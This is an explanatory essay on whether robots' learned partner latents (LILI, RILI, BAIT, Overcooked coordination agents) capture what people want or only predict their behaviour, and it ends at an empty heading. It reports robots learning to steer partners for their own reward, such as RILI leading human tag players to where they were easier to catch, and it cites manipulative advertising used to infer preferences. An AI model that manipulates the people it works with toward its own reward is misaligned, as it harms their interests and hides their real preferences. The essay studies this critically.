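# Do robots' predictive models of human partners represent what people want?

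## What a robot can learn from watching a partner

In human–robot collaboration, people and robots work on the same task, such as assembling furniture or passing tools. The robot does better when its software can anticipate the person. One way to achieve this is to train a neural network on past interactions. The network compresses them into a short list of numbers, which the robot uses to forecast what the person will do next or to choose a response. This list is called a *partner latent* ("latent" because nobody observes the numbers directly). People act for many reasons besides wanting, so the list doesn't necessarily represent what the person wants, even though roboticists often call it the partner's "intent" or "strategy".

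A tower-building task in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) shows the difficulty on a small scale. A person and a robot arm sit across a table from each other, each with a row of coloured blocks. In every round, each picks a block for their own tower, and the robot scores more the closer its hand gets to the block the person chose. The robot can't see that choice and has only its own positions, movements and scores as information.

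Suppose a person takes the red block near her hand every round and leaves the blue one at the far end of the row. She may want red. She may want blue but avoid the long reach because she often fumbles it. She may always start with red out of habit. She may be tired. Or the robot's arm may be blocking her view, and she hasn't noticed the blue block.

If the robot only has to match her next block, it should reach for red, and her reason for choosing red hardly matters. The reason matters once the robot can do anything else for her. If she cannot reach the blue block, handing it to her helps, but it would annoy her if she wants red. Pointing at the blue block helps if she had not seen it, but not if she has a sore arm.

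### Behaviour, wants and what lies between

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. It describes what she does but not why she does it. For example, her policy might be to take red nine times in ten when red is near and blue is far.

A *preference* is what a person wants from the task or from the robot. It can be an ordering of outcomes, such as a blue tower over a red one, or a weighting, such as colour mattering twice as much as speed. Economists have long inferred preferences directly from choices. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes the standard theory of revealed preference, in which a person prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when y is also available. By that rule the person at the table prefers red, which leaves out the other four explanations.

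A *reward function* represents preferences formally by giving each outcome a numerical score. For example, a blue block in her tower might be worth 10 to her and a red one 6. The particular numbers mean little because, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the order of her preferences.

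The *planner* is everything that turns what a partner wants, her reward function, into what she does, her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π, and they write that it "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". It includes an unsteady hand as well as a bad plan. The robot observes only the behaviour that π produces. Different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a robot cannot identify the right pair from behaviour alone, without assumptions about the planner.

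In Parekh and Losey's system, a network called the *encoder* turns the robot's record of a round into the partner latent. A second network, the *decoder*, uses the latent and the robot's movements to reconstruct the scores the robot received. If the robot's hand stopped over blue and the score was poor, the person's block must have been somewhere else, and the latent has to carry enough information for the decoder to reproduce that score. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstructed scores come close to the real ones. In the tower task, the "strategy" that the latent captures is the block the person picks. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes its latent as a representation of the other agent's policy, and its robot as learning "without recovering or accessing the other agent's reward function".

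A *preference estimate* is any quantity offered as a measure of a person's preference, however it was produced. The share of rounds in which she took red could be one, as could her own rating of the two colours. A number in a partner latent becomes one when somebody interprets it as how much she likes red, and that interpretation needs separate evidence.

### Skill, habit, fatigue and attention

If the invented scores stay at 10 for blue and 6 for red, she wants blue throughout, but each of four other causes can still make her take red.

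*Skill* here means how reliably a person can carry out an action she intends. Yadav and Duque (2023), in *Reflecting on what is "skill" in human motor skill learning*, find no consensus on the word, while *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* treats skill as practice-related improvement in a goal-directed action. Suppose that a dropped block is worth nothing to her and that she drops the blue one half the time. Reaching for blue then earns her 5 on average and reaching for red earns 6, so she takes red. With practice she drops blue only one time in five, which raises its average to 8, and she switches to blue even though her scores for the blocks haven't changed. If her skill is poor, she may also aim for one block and pick up the one next to it, so that the recorded action is not the one she chose.

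The arithmetic also shows that "she prefers red" is ambiguous. She would rather *reach for* red, given her hands, but she would still rather *have* blue, and only the second is a preference as defined above.

If a person reaches for a block out of *habit*, the scores have almost nothing to do with it. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, describe a habit as a stable pattern of behaviour that frequent repetition has made routine and effortless, even automatic and difficult to change. It becomes visible when a person carries it out even though it conflicts with her current goals. *Bad habits–good goals?* ties habit to a specific response in a specific context, and places responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control, so it may not be possible to classify a single reach as one or the other. The contrast still suggests a test. Under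 the definition in *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action is goal-directed when it responds both to changes in its consequences and to changes in their value. A researcher could therefore tell the person that red blocks no longer count towards the tower. If she still reaches for red, she is probably not acting on what she now wants.

Habit and skill are hard to tell apart in practice because both develop through repetition. *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* describes a large overlap between them, except that motor skill is meant to stay adaptable within its setting. A thousand rounds with the red block would probably make the partner quicker with it and more likely to take it without thinking.

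Behrens, Gube and colleagues (2022), in *Fatigue and Human Performance*, define the fatigue that a task brings on as a drop in motor or cognitive performance, a stronger feeling of fatigue, or both, and they note that either can change without the other. A tired arm drops the blue block more often, which affects her choice just as a loss of skill would. Feeling tired affects her choice by making the reach more of an effort. Suppose she never drops a block, and the effort of the long reach takes 2 off the value of blue in the morning, while the short reach takes nothing off the value of red. Blue is then worth 8 to her and red 6, so she takes blue. By late afternoon the same long reach takes off 5, which leaves blue at 5, so she takes red.

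Behrens and colleagues also distinguish this temporary state from trait fatigue, which lasts for weeks or months. The distinction matters for a robot that learns from repeated rounds, because temporary fatigue would tend to show up as a drift towards red over a session, while trait fatigue and a taste for red would both look like lasting facts about her.

*Attention* limits which blocks a person chooses among. In the model of Masatlioglu and colleagues, she picks the best of the alternatives she attends to, her "consideration set", rather than the best of everything available. They give the example of someone who chooses from the first page of search results when the item she would like most is on a later page. At the table, the blue block sits behind the robot's arm, so her consideration set holds only red and perhaps a green block. She picks red, the best of those, although she still ranks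 blue highest. She need not be careless to miss the blue block, since inspecting every option takes time and a sensible person may decide to look only at the near half of the row.

### When avoiding effort is what she wants

The fatigue example assumed that the effort of a long reach lies outside her preferences, but a person may want an easy afternoon just as sincerely as she wants a blue tower. If the effort goes into the reward function, "blue with a long reach" scores 5 and "red with a short reach" scores 6 in the afternoon, so tiredness has changed her preference to red. If the effort stays in the planner, the model predicts exactly the same reaches, but she has preferred blue all day and the long reach has become harder.

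People face this ambiguity whenever they explain each other's behaviour. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that we intuitively see others as maximising rewards minus costs, and they acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit more than one combination of the two. They suggest that people start by assuming that actions have costs and outcomes have rewards, and drop this assumption when it cannot explain what they see. The assumption is useful, but it is the observer's. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say explicitly that they are describing people's intuitive theory of action, not how people actually decide.

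Psychologists also disagree about how people value effort. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that effort is costly but can also add value, and *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders) restates this view. A 2026 review by Lucas Tian, Nathalie André and colleagues, covered by Neuroscience News in *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, goes further. It treats effort as a neutral cost, much like money, and argues that people avoid wasting it. If that is right, the person taking red doesn't dislike reaching itself but judges that blue isn't worth the reach, and a good reason to build in blue might change her mind.

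No definition will settle this for every case, but it helps to say which outcomes a preference ranks. The partner can have one ranking of finished towers and another of ways to spend the afternoon. Suppose the robot places the blue block in her hand. If she gladly builds with it, she had been avoiding the effort of reaching for it. If she is recovering from an arm injury and wants the exercise, she may wave the robot off and reach for the block herself. Anyone who says that a latent variable represents her preference therefore needs to specify which outcomes that preference ranks.

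### Predicting her and representing what she wants

It is easy to confuse whether a partner latent predicts a person with whether it represents what she wants. The usual measure of prediction is *predictive fit*, how accurately a model forecasts behaviour it was not trained on. For example, we could set aside twenty rounds, forecast her block in each, and count the correct forecasts. The latent represents what she wants only if we can recover her preference from its numbers and tell a change in preference from a change in her skill, habits, fatigue or attention. A *mixed latent* holds several causes of behaviour in the same numbers, but we may still be able to recover each cause.

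How well a robot predicts its partner can differ from how well it represents what she wants. A latent that encodes only "red, near end" may forecast her behaviour almost perfectly but carry no information about whether she likes red. If the robot instead knows that she wants blue but knows nothing about her reach, its forecasts will mostly be wrong.

Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, observe that different researchers use "intention" to mean a strategy, a choice of object or a preference. They are more careful in their own review, where they discuss fatigue, capability and trust under a separate heading from goals and note that a system can forecast a person's actions with or without a model of her intentions.

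Counting correct predictions doesn't show what a latent represents, so researchers need other evidence. Simulated partners can provide some, because a programmer wrote their reward functions and knows what they "want". A researcher can train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen property, such as the partner's goal, from the latent, and compare its output with the program. How much this tells us about people depends on the simulation. If the simulated partner never drops a block, for example, the researcher can't test whether the latent distinguishes accidents from preferences.

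With real people, a modeller can add a separate term for skill or fatigue. If a partner's apparent liking for red disappears once the model includes how often she drops the blue block, she had little or no preference for red, provided that the model describes her dropping correctly. The modeller can also ask for her *stated preference*, which is what a person reports wanting by rating, ranking, choosing between descriptions or setting a control. She may answer out of politeness or not know what she wants, but her answer doesn't depend on how easily she can reach a block.

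Another method is *intervention*, which means deliberately changing one cause of behaviour, or the latent itself, while holding everything else as steady as possible. One could let her rest for an hour, or swap the positions of the red and blue blocks, and watch both her hand and the latent. A number that stands for her taste in colours should stay the same when only the positions change. Removing a block can also reveal a preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing something a person never noticed leaves her consideration set unchanged. Under that assumption, if she stops choosing red when the green block is removed, she must have noticed green. She had therefore been choosing red while aware of green, which means she prefers red to green.

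A robot trying to learn why its partner didn't take the blue block will find it hard to change only one thing at a time. Sliding the block towards her gives her less far to reach, but it also brings the block out from behind the robot's arm. If she then takes it, she may have left it before because of limited skill, tiredness or not having seen it.

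## How robots learn partner latents and what the training asks of them

Parekh and Losey's tower-building robot extends an earlier system, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), which Xie and colleagues tested in simulations and in air hockey. Both systems train a partner latent to help forecast what will happen to the robot, and neither is trained on any measure of what the partner wants. If the latent does represent what the partner wants, it is because that information happened to improve the forecasts.

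### How LILI learns its latent

The robot meets another agent repeatedly in short rounds. Xie and colleagues assume the other agent keeps one strategy within a round but may change it before the next, partly in response to the robot. An air hockey opponent might shoot left, see the robot block that side, and aim down the middle next time. The robot cannot observe the strategy. It records only its own states (its position and sensor readings), its actions and its rewards (scores its designers programmed). The record of round i is written τᵢ.

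Before round i begins, the encoder reads the record of the previous round, τᵢ₋₁, and outputs the latent zᵢ, a list of eight numbers. The latent is therefore a forecast of the strategy to come, made from the last round alone. The decoder takes zᵢ together with the robot's state and action at each step of round i, and predicts the robot's next state and its reward. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise

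Σᵢ Σₜ log P(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁, rᵢ,ₜ | sᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = E(τᵢ₋₁).

Here i indexes the rounds, starting from the second, and t indexes the steps within a round. The letters s, a and r stand for the robot's state, action and reward, and E is the encoder. P is the probability that the decoder assigned to what happened. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes lower the total sharply. An outcome that the decoder assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1, and one that it assigned 0.01 adds about −4.6.

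Apart from z, every quantity in the formula is something the robot observed, did or received. The r is the robot's own reward, and the partner's reward function does not appear. This fits the paper's statement that its robot learns to influence the other agent without recovering that agent's reward function.

A second part of LILI learns how to act. It uses soft actor-critic, a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves its total reward by trial and error. One network, the actor, is the robot's policy, and it chooses actions from the current state and zᵢ. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. Full LILI maximises

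Σᵢ γⁱ × (expected total reward in round i),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rounds count for less. Because the sum runs over many rounds, the robot can gain by accepting a poor result now if that pushes the other agent towards a strategy that pays the robot better later. Xie and colleagues also trained a "no influence" version, which maximises only the reward of the current round.

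When the critic's estimates are wrong, training corrects the encoder as well as the critic, so two errors shape the latent's eight numbers, one in forecasting states and rewards and the other in estimating long-run reward. An air hockey latent could reduce both by encoding little more than "be on the left". In their account for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers describe the latent as capturing the other agent's "hidden, underlying intent", but neither error measures intent separately from its effects on the robot.

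### Trapping a target and blocking a puck

The clearest example of influence in Xie and colleagues' work is a simulated chase. The robot is a point moving on a flat surface, and it cannot see its target, which sits on a circle. The farther the robot is from the target, the more reward it loses. The target moves about 11 degrees clockwise if the robot finishes a round inside the circle, and the same distance counterclockwise if it finishes outside.

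The no-influence version learned to reach the target accurately in every round. Full LILI learned to stop short or overshoot so that the target went back and forth near the robot's starting point and the robot never had far to travel. It received more reward than the no-influence version, and almost as much as a comparison robot that was given the target's location.

To do this, the robot had to learn where the target was and how it would respond. The target was following a two-part rule, so it had no wants for the robot to learn. In another simulation, a spacecraft has to land on a pad that alternates between two positions whatever the spacecraft does, and the "other agent" is just whatever places the pad. LILI learned this task about as quickly as a robot that could see the pad's position. Since LILI handles a landing pad as readily as an opponent, it doesn't depend on its partner having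 preferences.

The forecasts depended on the partner being fairly regular. In the chase, LILI's final reward was about −0.7 against a target that always moved by the same amount. It fell to about −1.7 when random variation in the target's step was as large as the step itself, still far better than the −5.0 that soft actor-critic got without a latent. LILI did much worse when the target's move depended on the robot's last eleven rounds, scoring −4.5, not much better than the −5.2 of the robot with no latent. Xie and colleagues expected people to behave more like the simple cases because human memory and reasoning are limited.

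In the air hockey experiment, one robot arm shot and another defended. The shooter aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the defender had last blocked. A defender moving at random stopped 18% of shots. A defender trained with soft actor-critic and no latent learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last hundred shots, while LILI blocked 91%. The defender also earned a bonus for blocking on the left, and full LILI drew 41% of shots to that side. With the no-influence version, the shots were evenly spread.

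The researchers then tested the trained defender against one expert human, who had ten minutes to practise and took 40 recorded shots at each version. The robot without a latent blocked 18, and the no-influence version of LILI blocked 29. The human followed the same pattern as the robot shooter, according to the Stanford AI Lab account. The latent therefore still helped when a less accurate player carried out a familiar rule, but the test didn't include anybody who played in their own way, and one opponent is too few to learn much about people in general.

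Xie and colleagues did not run this test with full LILI because they judged its policy too brittle for people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against a robot's precise shots but failed more often against a person's slightly less accurate ones. Pandemic restrictions on their laboratory also prevented a planned study with at least ten participants. The fault they describe is in how the robot moved its paddle, so it is weak evidence either way about whether the latent suited human opponents. They left training with real people, and adapting to those people's preferences, to future work.

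### RILI adds a latent for how people change

LILI learns one rule for how strategies change and applies it to every partner, but people react differently. If the robot picks a green block, one person may copy it next time, another may avoid green, and a third may take no notice. RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) is an attempt to handle these differences.

*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) kept a single latent but gave the encoder the last four rounds instead of one, so that it could identify which rule a partner was following. It also stopped predicting states, so the decoder had to reproduce only the robot's rewards. The later version by Parekh and Losey splits the latent in two. The strategy latent z describes what the partner does in a round, and the dynamics latent, which we call d, describes how the partner changes strategy from one round to the next. Each is a list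 of ten numbers.

The encoder and decoder learn z by reconstructing a round's rewards, as the previous section described. The error they reduce is

L₁ = ‖ rᵢ − D(ξᵢ, zᵢ) ‖, where zᵢ = E(τᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the list of rewards in round i, ξᵢ is the robot's states and actions without the rewards, and D is the decoder. The bars denote the distance between the true and reconstructed rewards. Because the encoder already receives the rewards as input, this tests whether ten numbers can keep enough information about the round to reconstruct the rewards.

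The second error tests a real forecast. The dynamics encoder computes d from the last four strategy latents. A predictor F then combines d with the current strategy and the latest record to forecast the next strategy, and the decoder turns that forecast into rewards that the robot has not yet received:

L₂ = ‖ rᵢ₊₁ − D(ξᵢ₊₁, zᵢ₊₁) ‖, where zᵢ₊₁ = F(d, zᵢ, τᵢ).

Training minimises the sum of L₁, L₂ and a penalty that keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution. A separate procedure trains the robot's policy, which receives z, d and a measure of how uncertain the forecast is. In LILI the critic's error also changes the encoder, but in RILI only the prediction errors and the penalty do.

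A simplified tower task with invented numbers shows what z must represent to keep these errors low. Suppose the blocks stand in a line and the robot loses one point for every centimetre between its hand and the person's block. It scores −40 with its hand at 0 cm and −10 with its hand at 50 cm. Only a block at 40 cm fits both scores, and once z encodes that position, the decoder can compute the reward for any other hand position. Also encoding why the person chose that block would not improve L₁. Parekh and Losey similarly say that when their reward depends on the distance to the other agent, z should implicitly represent that agent's position.

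Her reasons are more relevant to L₂, because they may affect what she does next. If she takes red out of habit, she may keep taking it after the robot's arm moves aside, but if she hadn't seen blue, she may switch. A latent that distinguished the two reasons would then predict her choices better. But the training data must include rounds in which the two reasons lead to different choices, and the designers decide what the data include. In the tower study, the robot practised with a simulated human that had no favourite colour and followed one of three rules. The competitive version took the block farthest from the robot's last choice, the collaborative version copied the robot, and the independent version cycled through the blocks.

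### RILI's studies with people

Parekh and colleagues' experiment used a different tower task from the later one. The robot pushed four coloured blocks various distances towards a person, who stacked them. Its reward increased with each block in the right place in a target tower, which the participants didn't know. The researchers feared that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they assigned each participant a building rule. Of 18 participants, six built from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in.

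Each person built 35 towers, either with RILI or with SILI, a version of LILI that tries to keep the partner's strategy stable. In the last five rounds, RILI's robot scored significantly better. It spread the blocks out so that the participants' rules led them to the target tower, while SILI often left all the blocks at a similar distance, and people then stacked them more or less at random. RILI's robot had learned to use the order in which people picked up blocks, but the experimenters had assigned that order, so the result doesn't show which tower anyone would have liked to build.

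Parekh and Losey ran two further studies. In the first, 22 participants played a computer version of tag, each against both LILI and RILI. The player picked a hiding place on a circle, and the software tried to reach it without seeing it. Early players always went to the point opposite the software's last position, so the researchers limited how far players could move between rounds but otherwise let them choose where to hide. Each method started with no training and kept learning from one participant to the next, for 15,000 rounds in all.

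RILI caught players 37% more often than LILI and, over the last thousand rounds, led them to hide significantly more often in the upper half of the circle, near its own starting point. This repeats the trapping result with people in place of the simulated target. Here the experimenters knew something about what their partners wanted, because the rules required players to avoid capture. RILI influenced them towards places where they were easier to catch. It used its forecasts to increase the robot's reward, which in this game rose as the players did worse.

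The second study used the tower task from the previous section, with five blocks each and a real robot arm. After 10,000 practice rounds with the simulated human, the robot worked with 11 participants for 30 rounds under each method. To save time, participants pointed to their blocks instead of stacking them. The researchers asked each participant to decide on a pattern for choosing blocks, rather than choosing at random, and to keep to it throughout.

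RILI matched significantly more blocks than LILI overall, and did better with 10 of the 11 people. The other person had accidentally used different patterns with the two methods. LILI reached for the middle block in 86.7% of rounds, although people working with it chose that block only 33.6% of the time. Reaching for the middle is sensible for a robot that can't predict its partner's choice. If all five blocks are equally likely and stand one unit apart, the middle block is on average 1.2 units from the person's choice, while an end block is on average 2 units away. RILI reached for the middle block 24% of the time, close to the participants' 22%, and went to the end blocks about as often as they did.

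This is good evidence that RILI, after practising only with simulated partners, could forecast what people would do, but much weaker evidence about preferences. A participant who went through red, purple and orange in order was following a pattern, as the researchers had asked, so his next block might have been predictable even if he disliked its colour. The experiment could not have shown whether the latent represents liking for a colour, because it neither measured that liking nor varied it separately from the pattern.

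### What newer systems train their latents to do

By late 2026 much of this research had moved to video games in which two players share a score. The most common is *Overcooked*, where two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Researchers use it to study zero-shot coordination, the ability to work with a partner the software has not trained with. The results are relevant to robots, but the cooks move one square at a time, so the game leaves out most of the physical difficulties that affected LILI's paddle.

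In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a latent that two networks use. One predicts the next state of the whole kitchen, given the software's own action, and the other chooses actions that increase the shared score. Since the next state depends on both cooks, the latent must contain some information about the partner as well as the kitchen. When the researchers removed the prediction task, the software coordinated less well with new partners. In a study with 73 participants, their full system scored higher than the five alternatives, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

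Zhang and colleagues report that the latent can be used to predict a simulated partner's movements and reveals its level of skill. They built differences in skill into the training by including copies of each partner saved early, midway and late in its own learning. Chance differences in training also gave the partners different habits. When standing under a pot with an onion, one group of simulated cooks tended to turn left, while another tended to use the pot. The researchers describe these policies as "preferring" one move or the other, but all the partners had learned to maximise the same shared score, so there were no differences in reward function for the latent to represent.

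Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, study kitchens in which the software sees only the squares around it. Their system contains two kinds of code, the first of which is a latent that helps a decoder predict a partner's next action from the partner's history. The researchers say this latent captures factors "such as convention, preference, or execution style". The system uses it to generate varied simulated partners for the software to practise with, and it does not describe the person the software later meets.

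The second code does describe the current partner. It uses what the software has seen so far to predict the partner's location, next few actions and mix of actions further ahead. The researchers call this mix a "tendency". They also block the policy's reward from altering the code, so unlike LILI's latent, it is trained only to make these predictions. The "intention" in the title therefore means, in practice, where the partner is and what the partner will probably do.

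Yang and colleagues tested both codes. Latents from the same simulated partner clustered together better than under the alternative methods, so the first code helps to tell partners apart. To test the second, they zeroed the signal it sends to the policy and left the rest of the software unchanged. Scores dropped, most of all with the partners who spent the most time out of view. This is direct evidence that the software uses its forecast of a hidden partner. Neither test shows whether two partners with the same goal but different habits have similar codes, or whether the code changes when only the goal does. The researchers used partners built to have different "behavior preferences", so they may have been able to test the codes against known preferences, but with these partners they measured the score.

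Some latents that researchers link to human intent are really codes for the robot's own behaviour. In Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, z is a choice among five or six skills. A high-level network watches the game and picks a skill, and a low-level network carries it out. As well as the team's score, the low-level network earns a bonus:

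KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) ).

The bonus measures how far the robot's action probabilities under skill z differ from their average across all skills. If there are two equally likely skills, and one always moves left while the other always moves right, each earns a bonus of about 0.69. If both move left half the time, the bonus is zero. The bonus keeps the robot's skills distinct but doesn't depend on the partner's goals. Only the shared score rewards the robot for choosing a skill that suits the person.

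A companion paper, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), replaces this bonus with one that compares stretches of play. The new bonus encourages similar codes for stretches in which the robot used the same skill with different partners, and different codes for stretches in which it used different skills. The robot's skills still determine which stretches count as the same or different.

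Both papers claim that the robot's choice of skill aligns with human intent. As evidence, they show that stretches of play under the same skill form tight clusters, and they give example paths from sessions of about 80 seconds. In one example, the human went clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen and the robot adapted, which shows a match with the direction of travel. The person may have wanted to go clockwise, or may have started that way by chance and carried on. Ahmad and colleagues do not report a separate measure of the person's goal that could distinguish the two.

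The two papers' results with human participants should not count as two independent successes. The papers describe different methods, and one reports 24 valid participants while the other reports 19. Yet their mean scores in all five kitchens agree after rounding, both for the new methods and for the older method that each paper compares with its own.

*Learning to Assist* (2026) studies robot arms that help people with assembly. Its formal model includes the person's "latent collaborative intent", but the training data contain no separate labels for intent, only the robot's observations paired with the actions it should take. The paper assumes that the robot can identify the relevant intent from what it currently sees. An outstretched hand, for example, may mean that the robot should hand something over. This assumption is reasonable for deciding when to pass a part, but much less so for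 the partner who leaves the blue block at the far end of the table, because a single view of her reaching for red looks the same whether she likes red or is tired.

### Giving the latent a meaning in advance

Another approach is to decide what the numbers mean before the robot infers them. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. One set of numbers, z, gives the weights the driver puts on different concerns, such as losing progress and risking a collision. Another number, which we can call b, runs from 0 to 1 and represents how the driver sees the car, from assertive to defensive.

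The model predicts behaviour with a formula for a noisily rational driver, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−η × weighted cost). η sets how reliably the driver picks the action with the lower weighted cost. Suppose yielding loses one unit of progress, pushing ahead loses one unit of safety, and the driver's weights are 0.7 for progress and 0.3 for safety. Pushing ahead then has a weighted cost of 0.3 and yielding 0.7. With η at 5, the model gives an 88% chance that the driver pushes ahead. The car infers z and b with the same formula, by keeping many candidate values and giving more weight to those that make the driver's observed actions likely.

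These weights are much closer to a preference, as defined in the previous section, than LILI's eight numbers are, but their meaning still depends on the formula. A designer who assumed a different η, or left out a cost the driver cares about, would infer different weights from the same driving.

The way z and b interact raises a further difficulty. In the model, a driver who comes to see the car as defensive puts more weight on progress, and one who sees it as assertive puts more on safety. But a driver could value progress and safety as before and push ahead only because she now expects the car to give way. The model would still represent this as a change in how much she values each. Mun and colleagues call z a short-term strategy, which is a safer description. Their car merged about as successfully as earlier controllers that keep their influence by being unpredictable, and people trusted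 it more. Those results support using the model to control a car, but they don't show whether the inferred weights match what drivers say they care about.

### What good coordination is evidence for

When a robot does better with a latent than without it, and nothing else has changed, the latent must be supplying something useful. LILI's 91% against 44% and the drop in Yang and colleagues' scores are evidence of this kind. But we can't tell from a higher score alone whether that something is the partner's position, skill, habits or goals, and in several of these experiments the partners either had no goals or all had the same one.

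The shared score in *Overcooked* also doesn't necessarily reflect differences between human players. In the version that Ahmad and colleagues use, every soup delivered earns 20 points. Suppose one player enjoys filling pots and hates carrying plates. A robot that leaves her all the plates can still earn a high score, as long as she puts up with it. The robot may therefore learn to coordinate well with her without learning which job she prefers.

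The mathematical guarantee that Parekh and Losey give for RILI has the same scope. Suppose a robot has trained with N kinds of partner drawn at random from some population, and its average cost with them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is C. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost across the whole population is at most

C + √[ (K + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ],

where K measures how far the learned latents have moved from the standard distribution where they started. With 40 partners and δ set to 0.05, the square root is at least 0.26, so the guarantee is loose, although RILI's measured costs did stay below the bound in simulation. It covers new partners only if they come from the same population as the old ones. And it limits the robot's cost, which is the negative of the robot's own reward. A system could satisfy the bound with a latent that held only the positions of blocks.

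Participants' opinions come closer to what people want, since they don't depend on the robot's score. In Yang and colleagues' study, 66 people tried three kinds of software and most often ranked the new system first for ease of cooperation. This stated preference is useful to anyone choosing which system to deploy, but it concerns the software as a whole. A player could rank a robot first because it kept out of her way, which requires little more than predicting where she is going.

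## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Suppose the person building a tower beside the robot takes the red block 73% of the time and the blue block otherwise, when both are equally easy to reach. After enough rounds the robot can learn that figure accurately, but it still won't know how much she wants red, or whether she wants it at all.

To see why, it helps to turn the percentage into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of red divided by the probability of blue. Here that is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. A simple model of her choice is

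log-odds of red = β × d + h.

The number d is how much more she values the red block than the blue one. The *precision* β is how reliably she picks whatever she values more, and when β is zero her values don't affect her choice. The habit term h is her tendency to pick red regardless of how much she values it. Without h, this is the noisily rational formula that Mun and colleagues used for drivers.

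She may have a weak preference and choose reliably, with d = 1 and β = 1. She may have a strong preference and choose erratically, with d = 10 and β = 0.1. Or she may have no preference and a habit of h = 1. The log-odds are 1 in every case, so all three explanations predict that she will choose the same option 73% of the time, and more rounds of the same kind can't show which is right.

### Moving the blocks

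The robot could learn more by changing the distances. Suppose each extra 10 cm of reach lowers a block's value to the person by one unit, and the red block is 10x cm farther away than the blue one. The log-odds that she takes red are then β × (d − x) + h. The table gives the chance that she takes red, with β = 1 except for the erratic person. The last row adds a different kind of habit, which fully determines her choice in 46% of rounds; in the others, she chooses by effort alone.

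| Explanation | Equal distance | Red 10 cm farther | Red 50 cm farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, reliable choice | 73% | 50% | 2% |
| Strong preference, erratic choice | 73% | 71% | 62% |
| No preference, habit that adds to the log-odds | 73% | 50% | 2% |
| No preference, habit that takes over in some rounds | 73% | 61% | 46% |

Moving red farther away distinguishes the strong preference from the weak one. When red is 50 cm farther away, the person who prefers it by ten units still takes it most of the time, while the person who prefers it by one unit almost never does. This comparison works only because we fixed in advance how much value each extra 10 cm of reach subtracts. If it subtracted ten units for the erratic person instead of one, her choices would match the reliable person's in every column. Confusing the two people would then do little harm, because red would be worth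 an extra 10 cm of reach to both, and they would have the same preference in different units.

The weak preference and the first kind of habit give the same figures at every distance. The second kind of habit can be detected, because the person chooses red at least 46% of the time, however far away the block is. So the robot's designers need a view about how habits work before they can detect one this way. They must also assume that moving a block changes only the effort of reaching it, not the person's precision, habit or view of the blocks.

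Changing what red is worth would distinguish the people in the first and third rows. Suppose blue is worth two units to both people, and red blocks stop counting towards the tower, so red is worth nothing. At equal distances, the person who had preferred red takes it 12% of the time, and the person with the habit takes it 27%. This test assumes that both people value blue equally, because a difference in how much they value it could produce the same gap.

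### Every preference fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows more than a robot could learn by watching a person in every possible situation. The observer already knows the person's complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and exactly how the environment works. Such an observer predicts her perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching her. Better training for systems like LILI and RILI could at most give a robot the knowledge this observer starts with.

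The observer has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy, every reward function forms a compatible pair with some planner. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

In the table example, the theorem means the person could want a red tower, a blue tower or a heap of blocks on the floor. A planner that makes her take red blocks whatever she wants fits all three goals. This planner is absurd, but it makes no false predictions, so no observation counts against it. To reject it, the observer needs a prior view about how people's wants affect their actions.

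Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because if every reward function remains a candidate, no policy is safe for all of them. The *regret* of a robot's policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

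The same freedom makes it hard to interpret behaviour that the robot has influenced. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. In Parekh and Losey's game of tag, the players whom RILI led towards the upper half of the circle may have come to like it there or may have wanted to escape the whole time. Their behaviour fits both explanations, and the only reason to prefer the second is the rules of the game.

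### Why the simplest explanation does not help

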